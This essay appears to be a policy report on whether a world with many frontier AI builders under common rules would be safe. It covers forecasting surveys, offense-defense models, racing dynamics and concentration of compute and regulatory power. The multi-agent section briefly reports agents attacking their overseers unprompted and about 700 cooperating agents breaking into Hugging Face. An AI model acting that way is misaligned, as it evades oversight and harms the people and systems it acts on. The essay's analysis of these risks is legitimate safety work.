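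On governance, 20 percent of the Atlantic Council's respondents chose technology as the field in which international cooperation would grow most over the decade, slightly more than chose climate change and far more than the 4 percent who chose nuclear non-proliferation. But the question only compares fields, so a respondent who expected almost no cooperation anywhere could still have picked technology. Seventy-one percent expected the United Nations to become less influential and 6 percent expected it to become more influential, which counts against a UN-led route to common rules.

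The same Atlantic Council survey suggests that one of CFR's trigger events, a conflict between the United States and China, is a real possibility. Seventy percent of respondents thought China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, and over 40 percent expected another world war. CFR's respondents mostly thought such a conflict would both concentrate capability and fragment governance. Even if the danger is only half as great as the Atlantic Council's respondents think, a war may be one of the main ways Inclusive Governance could fail, regardless of what happens to training costs or inspections.

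LEAP's round on major risks came closer to governance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes its questions, including one on the probability that a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. A high probability would show that governments are willing to act, but it would not be evidence of common rules, since a government can act alone, as the United States did in June 2026. Another round, described in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, covers whether AI will speed up AI research and what this would do for the leading companies, which bears on the capability half.

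*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of AI risks, used a different method, a Delphi study, with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds and could change their answers after reading one another's ratings and reasons. For each of 24 risks, they estimated how likely various levels of harm were over the next five years. The worst level, catastrophic, meant for example over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses.

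The experts rated the risks in two possible futures, one in which governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks, and one in which they make "pragmatic" efforts that are worth their cost. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states racing for advantage release unsafe systems. Without new measures, the experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, with a confidence interval from 12 to about 22 percent. With pragmatic efforts, five risks stayed above 10 percent, and competitive dynamics was not among them.

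So the panel thought that fairly ordinary measures would help with racing, but it did not estimate whether governments would adopt them. "Pragmatic" measures also need not be common, binding or verified. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, calls for enforced rules and says that some risks may need international coordination, since one country's regulations cannot protect the world if other countries have none. This is an argument for what governments should do, not a forecast that they will do it.

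Saeri and colleagues warn that their percentages summarise what the experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Small changes in the definition of a catastrophe could move some risks across the 10 percent threshold. The definition also puts the permanent loss of democracy worldwide in the same category as a financial loss of $100 billion, so two experts could give the same probability while thinking of very different events.

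### Questions that would give a better estimate

The Delphi method would suit CFR's capability question well. Saeri and colleagues note that it can remove disagreement caused only by misunderstood definitions. If CFR showed each camp the other's reasons and let people answer again, some might find that they agreed about the future but had read "independent frontier development capacity" differently. If the two camps still disagreed, it would more likely be about whether AI will become cheaper to build.

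The wording could also be tighter. A survey meant to estimate the chance of Inclusive Governance would ask for probabilities, define its terms so that people could later check the result, and ask about common rules separately for worlds with many builders and worlds with few. For example:

1. What is the probability that, at the end of 2035, at least 24 organisations in at least ten countries will each have trained their own base model that performs within six months of the best on private tests?
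2. If that happens, what is the probability that the United States, China, the European Union and India will all be bound by the same rules on training or releasing such models, with outside inspection and penalties?
3. If it does not happen, what is the probability of such rules?
4. How would your answers to the second and third questions change if the rules had to be in force before 2030?

Multiplying the first two answers gives the chance of Inclusive Governance. The third answer shows whether the respondent thinks having many builders makes agreement harder or easier, which cannot be inferred from CFR's separate sliders. The fourth would identify respondents who think governments must agree before the newcomers have laboratories to protect. Putting the same questions to people in Beijing, Delhi and Brussels, and to people who train models for a living, would show whether the answers depend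 mainly on who is answering.

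## Testing whether such a world would be safe and stable

People who favour widely distributed AI often expect it to be safer as well as fairer. They argue that with many capable builders, no single one could easily dominate or ruin the rest, everybody would have tools for defence, and common rules would restrain the most dangerous uses. This argument is fairly strong for cyberattacks, because the world can survive many of them and learn from each. It is much weaker for dangers that could kill millions of people the first time anyone's precautions failed.

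### The case for many builders

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) calls for faster development of defensive technology, provided that it does not give more power to a central authority. He thinks these two aims support each other, because small countries and ordinary people can protect themselves when defence is easy. If attack is easy instead, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. He therefore does not think wide distribution is enough, and he criticises enthusiasts of decentralised AI for neglecting defence.

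He illustrates his hopes with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Pocket air testers receive an update that detects the new virus, filtered air slows its spread, and the outbreak ends in two months even though only about 60 percent of people follow the basic advice on masks and staying at home. These numbers are plausible. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filtered air halves that to 1.5. If 60 percent of people then pass on 60 percent fewer infections, the average falls to 0.96 and the outbreak shrinks. These defences work even if nobody finds out who released the virus or whether an AI model helped.

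In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case for resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm. They reject nonproliferation partly because it can fail suddenly if somebody steals a model or finds a cheaper way to train one. When few developers build models, many products also depend on the same model and share its flaws, much as worms spread quickly in the 2000s because so many computers ran Windows.

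*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise recommends that, as developers multiply and become harder to control, societies also reduce the harm a given spread of AI would cause.

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) explains why this work is urgent. Any given level of AI ability keeps getting cheaper to match, so a government that fears a particular ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, can only delay its spread. Toner calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could use it to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and help power companies improve their security. They could lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier or by slightly slowing their release.

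Inclusive Governance could shorten this buffer, which is the gap between the best models and those that anyone can get. If dozens of builders reached the frontier together and one of them published its model immediately, there would be no gap unless the common rules made every builder wait before publishing.

These arguments mostly concern people who misuse AI. Toner says hers does not cover AI systems that escape human control, because people have long adapted to dangerous tools but have never lived with machines more capable than themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor consider loss of control a speculative risk, but they admit that some measures they favour, including open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to be ready to change course.

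### Fifty chances of a catastrophe

Suppose each of n builders has the same yearly chance p, say 1 percent, of causing a catastrophe, either by its own actions or by letting somebody misuse its models. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Builders | Each builder's yearly chance | At least one catastrophe in a year | At least one in ten years |
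|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 percent | 3 percent | 26 percent |
| 50 | 1 percent | 39 percent | 99 percent |
| 3 | 0.1 percent | 0.3 percent | 3 percent |
| 50 | 0.1 percent | 5 percent | 39 percent |

Fifty builders under rules that made each of them ten times safer would still be more dangerous than three builders without such rules. To match the three, each of the fifty would have to cut its yearly risk to about 0.06 percent. The three could also adopt the same rules, which would cut their combined yearly risk to 0.3 percent.

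The 1 percent is invented, and real builders would not fail independently. If all fifty started from the same published model, one hidden flaw might affect them all in the same year. In the extreme case, where either all of them fail or none does, the yearly chance of any catastrophe is only 1 percent, but fifty would happen together. The average is half a catastrophe a year whether the builders fail independently or all at once. Many small disasters may be easier to survive than one that strikes everywhere at once, so a lower chance of any catastrophe does not always make the world safer.

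Not knowing the true risk has a similar effect. Suppose it is equally likely that all the builders are harmless or that each carries a 2 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. The average yearly chance per builder is still 1 percent, but the chance of a catastrophe in the first year falls from 39 to 32 percent. A quiet year would then raise the chance that the builders are harmless from 50 to 73 percent. People could easily relax too much after a few quiet years, when they might still just have been lucky.

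Some builders would also be riskier than others. If forty-five of them had a 0.1 percent chance each and five had a 5 percent chance each, the combined yearly risk would be about 26 percent. Making the forty-five perfectly safe would lower it only to 23 percent. A high average level of compliance would therefore be weak evidence of safety if inspectors could not reach the few worst builders.

Supporters of wide distribution reasonably reply that each builder's chance depends on everyone else's defences. In a world of fifty builders, an attacker faces forty-nine others with similar tools. If their defences stopped nine attempts in ten, a 1 percent chance would become 0.1 percent even without rules. Whether that is realistic depends on how much the technology helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

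### Whether defence keeps up with attack

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies what happens when attackers and defenders both become stronger. In one of its models, a piece of software has N hidden flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and repairs D. On average, the attacker then has A × (N − D) / N usable flaws.

Suppose a piece of software has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find 10 of them at random. On average, the attacker will have 9 that the defender missed. That number rises to 25 if both find 50, then falls to 9 if both find 90 and to zero if both find them all. Better tools for both sides help the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern for invasions as both armies grow, because a small defending army leaves gaps along a border that a large one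 can fill.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that attackers and defenders find software flaws independently and that nobody introduces new ones. If both sides used similar AI tools, they would probably find many of the same flaws, which favours the defender. A steady supply of new software favours the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore call the short-run effect of automation ambiguous. In the long run, they expect defence to win if defenders can find most flaws faster than programmers create them.

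If the model is extended to fifty builders, the outcome depends heavily on whether defenders share what they find. Suppose fifty attackers each find a random 10 of the 100 flaws. A defender who works alone and also finds 10 leaves about 90 flaws that at least one attacker can use. If fifty defenders each find 10 and share them, they miss only about half a flaw on average. Real discoveries would overlap more, but a common rule requiring builders to share the flaws they find could still be one of the most useful in the treaty.

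The rule would not be easy to enforce. Governments stockpile undisclosed flaws for spying and sabotage. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear site used four of them. Belmark's intelligence service would have the same reason to keep its best discoveries secret while benefiting from those that others disclose.

Finding a flaw also doesn't protect users until they install a repair. Once a developer publishes the repair, attackers can use it to locate the flaw, as when GLM-5.3 built attacks from Firefox's repairs. The number of days between a repair's release and its installation is therefore better evidence of security than the number of flaws an AI model can find.

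The history of cybersecurity gives some reason for hope. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have long searched for software flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools were free to everyone, yet they became mainly defensive, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. The change was not painless, since for a time teenagers could knock major shopping sites offline. Kapoor and Narayanan worry most about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which often lack the skills and money to protect themselves.

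AI could do some of this protective work. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) proposes models that learn how a system normally behaves, flag anything unusual and contain it before a human notices. Such models would help a hospital without a security team if someone paid to install them and they did not mistakenly shut down the wards.

Biological defence is slower than software defence. A software company can send a patch to a billion devices overnight, whereas a vaccine needs trials, factories and people to give the injections. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model is also hard to apply, because defenders cannot eliminate a short list of possible pathogens one by one. They need measures that work against most pathogens, such as clean air, protective equipment and the broad-spectrum antiviral drugs that Toner recommends.

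A biological attack takes more steps, though. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that a chatbot cannot supply the materials, equipment and practical skill attackers need, so governments can still obstruct attackers as they try to acquire these. Such controls matter more as strong models move to local hardware. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that no cloud company can detect misuse there.

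So far there is better evidence of the threat than of the protection against it. Toner quotes OpenAI's finding in early 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and concludes that the time to prepare defences had already begun. Useful measures of progress would include the share of DNA suppliers that catch a disguised order for a dangerous sequence, and the number of weeks between identifying a new virus and mass-producing a vaccine. A new AI model that can design vaccines would be weaker evidence of progress unless factories and regulators could keep up with it.

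*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* argues that deaths in war do not measure the balance between attack and defence. Few people might die because attack is difficult, or because it is so easy and terrible that everybody is afraid to start. The lack of a clear long-run trend in war deaths, despite enormous changes in weapons, may therefore be less reassuring than some people think.

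Better defences can make war more likely. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, a reply to Buterin's philosophy, gives the example of anti-ballistic missiles. A country that could shoot down its enemy's missiles would have less to fear from striking first, so the enemy might feel pressured to strike before those defences were ready. The essay concludes that peace depends more on statecraft than on inventions, although it describes some defensive work as promising, especially in biology.

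*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate advantage, which leads them to spend heavily on weapons and fight large wars. A large advantage for attack makes war likely, but shorter and cheaper. If AI began by strongly favouring attack, a modest improvement in defence could therefore leave states worse off for a time. The result may not carry over to fifty states, or to weapons that make even a short war ruinous.

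### Inventions that no one can safely have

Some technologies may be impossible to defend against. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not keep the method secret for long or eliminate the materials. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people.

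Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, countries have no reliable way to solve their shared problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or the loss of over half the world's economic output for more than a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

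He describes four kinds of vulnerability, and common rules on AI would be more useful against some than others.

| Bostrom's example | How devastation happens | What common rules on AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Delay access, but do little once the method is everywhere |
| Safe first strike | Powerful actors gain by using a devastating weapon | Reduce the danger, if the rules bind armed forces and rivals trust the inspections |
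| Worse global warming | A great many actors each gain from doing slight damage | Remove much of the incentive, because competitors face the same limits |
| Surprising strangelets | A technology has a hidden danger that even careful, coordinated actors miss | Help only if the required tests reveal the danger; otherwise spread the same mistake |

The first row is the hardest case for Inclusive Governance, because punishment does not deter someone who is willing to die. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of such people might reduce the danger by only 5 or 10 percent.

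Suppose, for example, that 10,000 people would use such a weapon, and nobody knows how many of them it would take to devastate civilisation. The number is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 10,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Halving the number of willing attackers to 5,000 helps only if the number needed is between 5,000 and 10,000, which has a chance of about 7.5 percent. A rule that kept a dangerous AI model from half the people who wanted to misuse it would help just as little.

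Bostrom concludes that a general ability to stabilise such a world would require both strong global governance and extremely effective policing within each country. CFR's common rules would provide part of the governance but none of the policing. Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear and AI would monitor continuously. He says little about the drawbacks of such measures because they are already well known.

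Buterin objects that the central authority is often the source of the danger. He cites the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. Such a mistake could do more harm if every country had to follow the same authority. Constant surveillance might also drive more people to extremism. These are reasons to fear central control and surveillance, but they would not make an easily made weapon any less destructive.

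Narrower measures might be enough for particular dangers. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that people would not buy their own synthesis machines. Dozens of countries could then build frontier AI while only those few companies synthesized DNA. Restricting a dangerous step in this way is probably the most practical way to combine widely distributed AI with protection against the worst attacks, but it works only for dangers that depend on a step that can be restricted.

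### Racing to be first

Adding builders might also make all of them more careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety level finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

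A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, a team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But lower safety also makes disaster more likely in cases where the team would have won anyway, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n, where n is the number of teams. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Disaster is more likely with more teams because each team is less likely to win and so has less to gain from being careful.

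The values in the table come from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with enmity set to 0.5. When μ is 1, abandoning all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible advantage in skill. When μ is 10, skill matters much more.

| What each team knows | 3 teams, μ = 1 | 50 teams, μ = 1 | 3 teams, μ = 10 | 50 teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 33 percent | 96 percent | 0 percent | 60 percent |
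| Only its own skill | 63 percent | 96 percent | 0.2 percent | 62 percent |
| Everyone's skill | 53 percent | 96 percent | 7 percent | 64 percent |

Extra teams can reduce the danger only when teams know just their own skill and skill matters enough. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With an enmity of 0.5, however, fifty teams are safer than three only when μ is above about 28. Above that level the chance of disaster is below 0.01 percent with either number of teams, so the extra teams make little practical difference.

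Under this model, inspectors also have reason to be careful about what they reveal. With three teams and a μ of 10, letting the teams see each other's skill raises the danger from 0.2 to 7 percent, because a leader who sees a close rival cuts corners on safety. Inspections that report only whether a laboratory passed would avoid this. With fifty teams, seeing each other's skill hardly matters, since the danger is above 60 percent either way.

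These percentages are not forecasts, because Armstrong and colleagues assume one race with one winner, while Inclusive Governance starts with dozens of builders that already have frontier AI. In that world, being first to the next improvement might be worth only a few months of extra sales. If that reduced enmity to 0.1, the danger for fifty teams that don't know any team's skill, including their own, would fall from 60 percent to zero when μ is 10. The model is more relevant if a further breakthrough could give its owner a lasting advantage. The model also leaves out disasters caused by the losers, which makes a world of many builders look safer than it would be.

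One comment in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion, suggests adding a government regulator to the model. Another notes that teams may need some safety to make their systems work at all. Customers avoid unreliable products, but they have less reason to reward a company for spending three months checking whether its model could help someone make a pathogen.

A regulator would need to be stricter with fifty teams than with three. Suppose all teams are completely safe, μ is 10 and enmity is 0.5. A team that secretly cuts its safety by one percentage point gains 0.0005 from its better chance of winning. With three teams, it loses 0.0033 from the added danger, so it has no reason to cheat. With fifty, it loses only 0.0002, so it benefits from cheating unless inspectors are likely to notice.

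Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, agreeing on common aims and merging teams. Common rules fit the first two well. Mergers would make the race safer by concentrating AI in fewer teams, but Inclusive Governance requires AI to be widely distributed.

### Harm without a rule-breaker

Even if every builder obeyed the rules, the way AI systems interact could still harm people. The researcher Andrew Critch described such a case in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Companies hand their management to AI systems, one after another, because those that do so grow faster. The automated companies trade mainly with each other and gradually use up resources that people need and machines do not, such as drinking water. Nobody plans this, and a company that held back would lose its business to the rest.

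Critch's story is a thought experiment, but much simpler programs have produced harmless versions of the same problem. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used software that set each seller's price based on the other's. One program set its price slightly below the other seller's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Both prices rose by roughly 27 percent each round, until a book about flies was listed for more than $23 million.

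*The AI risk repository* (2024) describes three ways groups of agents can fail. Agents that share a goal may not coordinate, agents with different goals may fight, and agents may cooperate in ways people do not want, such as keeping prices high. It also notes that agents can be "individually safe but collectively dangerous". *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) discusses the same failures, with case studies of coordination failures in driving, falsehoods that spread through networks of AI systems, and agents that attack their overseers unprompted.

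Testing each model on its own before release would miss many of these problems. Fifty models form 19,600 groups of three, and some failures might appear only when millions of copies interact. Inspectors could simulate a few important settings, such as a stock market or an electricity grid, but they would have to guess which combinations of models mattered.

The number of builders may matter less than the number of agents. The nearly 700 agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 all ran on one company's models. They were not obeying the rules, but their cooperation shows that a world with three builders would face much of the same danger as one with fifty. Fifty builders might make collusion harder if their agents differed more than copies of one model do, but such agents could also misunderstand each other more often.

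Narayanan and Kapoor note, somewhat reassuringly, that organisations usually give an AI system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important tasks. This is a sensible safeguard against unreliable systems, but it does not help much if each system works well on its own and the problems come from combining them.

Common rules could address that more directly. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and governments could require similar automatic stops where AI agents trade or manage electricity. If every major country also protected its drinking water, no company would gain by moving to one that didn't. This gives Inclusive Governance an advantage over Fragmented Multipolarity, provided the rules cover what AI systems do together as well as how each builder trains its models.

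### How strong enforcement would have to be

Rules and defences can partly replace each other. Suppose again that each of fifty builders would have a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe without either. Rules prevent some of these catastrophes, and defences stop a share of the rest. For a given share stopped by defences, the table shows what share the rules must prevent to keep the total risk near 1 percent a year.

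| Share that defences stop | Share that rules must prevent |
|---|---|
| None | 98 percent |
| 50 percent | 96 percent |
| 80 percent | 90 percent |
| 95 percent | 60 percent |

Even a 1 percent chance each year adds up to almost 10 percent over a decade. If people would accept only a 1 percent chance over the decade, and defences stopped 80 percent of attempts, the rules would have to prevent about 99 percent of attempts from being made.

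Such a world could withstand most cyberattacks even with fairly weak enforcement, because defenders can repair systems, restore data and learn from each attack. The rules mainly need to give defenders early access to new models and make builders share the flaws they find. Biological attacks call for much stricter rules, because defences are slower and a single failure could be catastrophic. If anyone could cause mass destruction with a published model and ordinary materials, rules for fifty builders would come too late, because there would be millions of possible attackers.

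The rules would also have to cover armed forces. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of a disaster involving superintelligent AI, and that governments will exempt their own forces from safety rules by default. If ten of the fifty builders were military laboratories outside the treaty, and each still had a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, the chance that at least one of them would do so would be almost 10 percent a year, however well the other forty behaved.

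Weak public administration could undermine the defenses such a world would need. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that resilience needs laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US government is not good at this kind of work. Dozens of other governments would have to do it too. A treaty might therefore need to fund disease monitoring and hospital computer security in poorer countries, just as it would fund inspectors.

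Buterin proposes an emergency brake in case liability laws and better defences are not enough. Large AI chips would run only with weekly approval from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. By withholding approval, these bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two while people prepared. Each approval would cover all the chips or none, so nobody could use the system to shut down chips in Belmark and spare those in the United States. Builders would be independent of one another, but none could train a model without the three bodies' consent.

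## Testing whether control could still be concentrated

Control is concentrated when a few people, firms, states or AI systems can decide outcomes for everyone else. The three bodies in Buterin's plan would have this kind of control. Control can be concentrated even where dozens of actors build frontier AI. To test for it, a reader can ask who owns the computing power, who writes the rules and who enforces them. A reader can also ask whether one actor could pull ahead or seize power, and whether people could lose their influence even if no one seizes power.

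### Who owns the compute?

Suppose fifty developers have equally good models, but one owns 60 percent of the computing power and the other forty-nine share the rest equally. If the world's chips could run 100 million copies of such a model at once, the largest developer could run 60 million and each of the others about 800,000. The largest developer could then look for software flaws, design products or write to voters on more than seventy times the scale of any competitor.

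Economists express this as an effective number of firms, N = 1 / Σsᵢ², which is 1 divided by the sum of the firms' squared shares. Fifty equal developers have an effective number of 50. In the example, the largest developer's 60 percent share adds 0.36 to the sum and the other forty-nine together add 0.003, so the effective number is about 2.75. It would be about 6 if the largest had 40 percent, and about 19 if it had 20 percent.

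The table applies the formula to real shares. The effective numbers are upper limits, because the published figures cover only the largest shares and counting the rest could only lower each number.

| What is shared out | Largest shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of contract chip manufacturers, second quarter of 2026 | TSMC 72.5 percent | Under 2 firms |
| Performance of AI chip clusters, May 2025 | United States about 75 percent, China 15 percent | Under 2 countries |
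| Ownership of AI computing power, end of 2025 | Google about 25 percent; Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle about 46 percent together | Under 9 firms |
| Revenue from cloud infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon 26 percent, Microsoft 19 percent, Google 16 percent | Under 8 firms |

The manufacturing figure comes from Focus Taiwan and covers all chips, not only AI chips. Segal gives the figures for clusters, the groups of linked chips in data centres. Ownership is becoming more concentrated, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, which puts the five American companies' combined share at 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies together own just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or computing power rented abroad.

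The cloud market, by contrast, is becoming slightly less concentrated. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put the three largest providers' share of spending at 63 percent in the third quarter of 2025, and TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) put it at 61 percent a year later. Some of the newcomers are AI developers. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) lists SpaceX and its AI business at 3 percent and Anthropic at 2 percent. But only about a third of this market is for AI, so it is a rough guide to concentration in AI.

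The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips five leading developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The effective number of developers among these five is about 4.5, so no single one dominates. The estimates are rough, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

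OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. Anthropic rents most of its computing power from Google and Amazon, and Google is also a competitor. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from another competitor, xAI, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. The effective number does not measure this kind of dependence. Fifty equal developers that all rented from one company would still have an effective number of 50, although that company could shut down any of them.

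The best reply to fears about the leading laboratories, from the same Epoch AI article, is that the five biggest probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest ran other companies' models, recommended videos and chose advertisements. But the leading laboratories' share could grow quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent and their computing power quadruples each year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80 percent within five years. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and such growth may be too expensive to last, since the industry's investment is already near $1 trillion a year.

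Control could still be concentrated even if models are published. Widder, Whittaker and West (2024), in *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, argue that claims about open AI often distract from the concentration of large-scale development and deployment in a few companies. They also think people wrongly apply ideas from open-source software to AI. A student can rebuild and improve a free text editor on a laptop, but retraining a frontier model takes a data centre. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) summarises their case as being that even the most open releases do not democratise research and development, because that work still needs hardware on this scale.

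Market figures so far support the view that control could stay concentrated even when open models are available. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cites research in which closed models had 80 percent of usage and 95 percent of revenue, although open models cost a sixth as much to deploy. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) compares AI to operating systems, where Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate despite decades of free alternatives. Developers also keep some control over the models they release openly. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) notes that they decide what to release, when and on what conditions, and build their own values into the model.

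### Who writes the rules?

A regulator is captured when it serves the companies it is supposed to control, and this rarely takes bribery. Officials who write tests for frontier models need to know how the models fail, and the people who know best work for the developers. Segal observes that the leading laboratories understand the technology better than their regulators do. The funding gap is also large. The US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-military AI research in fiscal year 2025, roughly a thirtieth of what private investors put into American AI in 2024.

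Rules can favour large companies even if nobody intends it. Suppose testing, audits and paperwork cost every frontier developer $150 million a year. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue would spend half a percent of it on compliance. But if fifty smaller developers shared $5 billion of annual profit equally, each would earn $100 million, too little to cover the cost. Some would have to close or merge until at most thirty-three were left. A treaty could therefore concentrate capability, as 43 percent of CFR's respondents expected, even if it didn't limit the number of developers.

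Governments can reduce this effect by paying for shared testing centres or by charging fees in proportion to revenue. They can't simply exempt small developers from safety tests, because a small laboratory's model may be just as dangerous. A useful measure would be how long a new laboratory takes to get its first approval compared with an established one.

CFR's respondents worried about AI companies' growing power. Brandt and Segal report that three-quarters expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over states, and almost 70 percent thought frontier laboratories would gain the most. Only 5 percent expected courts, regulators and other domestic institutions to keep up with AI. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Mistral attended the G7 summit in June 2026, which Brandt and Segal take as a sign that power is already shifting.

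*The AI power paradox* (2023), which the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman co-wrote, proposes an even more formal role for companies. It argues that they should sign international agreements alongside governments, because governments neither understand nor control AI. It concedes that companies have no democratic mandate. The proposal would be safer if signing meant only accepting duties. A company that could also vote on the rules, or block changes to them, would be regulating itself and its competitors.

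Segal describes how a powerful company in a dispute with a small country, over taxes for instance, could cut off the country's access to models, data or computing power. In Özcan and colleagues' "Silicon Blackmail" scenario, a handful of firms control AI so completely that even governments cannot challenge them.

But recent evidence suggests that the largest states still have power over AI companies. After Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, even as American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. Segal notes that in China the Communist Party is clearly in command. Companies may therefore gain leverage over Belmark long before they have much over Washington or Beijing.

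Having many developers could make regulatory capture harder, because fifty companies would struggle more than three to agree on what to lobby for. That protection doesn't apply where the state owns the laboratory. If Belmark's government owned the country's only frontier laboratory, its negotiators would represent both the regulator and the regulated company.

### Who enforces them?

A body that could inspect every AI laboratory and stop any training run would know more about frontier AI than any single developer. It could also ruin a company by delaying an approval for a few months. Whoever controlled this body could control AI development without building any AI themselves, by deciding who was allowed to build it.

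The economist Bryan Caplan described the extreme danger, a lasting totalitarian world government, in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Totalitarian governments have tended to soften when a dictator died and less zealous successors took over. They have also suffered from comparison with freer, richer neighbours. A world government would have no neighbours, and better surveillance could help it suppress dissent. Caplan guessed there was a 5 percent chance of a totalitarian world government arising within the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more. He warned against turning to world government as protection from other catastrophes.

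An AI inspectorate would be far weaker than a world government, with no army and no power to tax, and it would probably struggle to get into Chinese and American data centres. But power can grow after a crisis. In the Decentralised Mayhem scenario, a wave of automated hacking leads the European Union to turn its cybersecurity agency into what Özcan and colleagues describe as a supranational police force with emergency powers. People who had just lost access to their hospital records might welcome that, and few would ask when the powers would end.

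The usual protection against concentrated control is to divide authority. One body could write the rules, another inspect laboratories and a third decide whether to stop a training run. Several bodies could also share the power to stop one, as in Buterin's plan. Suppose each of three bodies has a 10 percent chance of supporting an unjustified shutdown, perhaps because a rival company has captured it, and a 10 percent chance of opposing a justified one. If the bodies decide independently, the chance of a wrong decision depends heavily on how many votes a shutdown requires.

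| Who must agree to a shutdown | Chance that an unjustified shutdown goes ahead | Chance that a justified shutdown fails |
|---|---|---|
| One body acting alone | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| Any one of the three | 27 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Any two of the three | 2.8 percent | 2.8 percent |
| All three | 0.1 percent | 27 percent |

Requiring two of the three bodies to agree is the best choice if both mistakes are equally bad. If one missed danger could kill millions of people, a treaty might instead let any one body order a short pause and require two to extend it. Neither rule helps if the same great power appoints the members of all three bodies, because they would then fail together.

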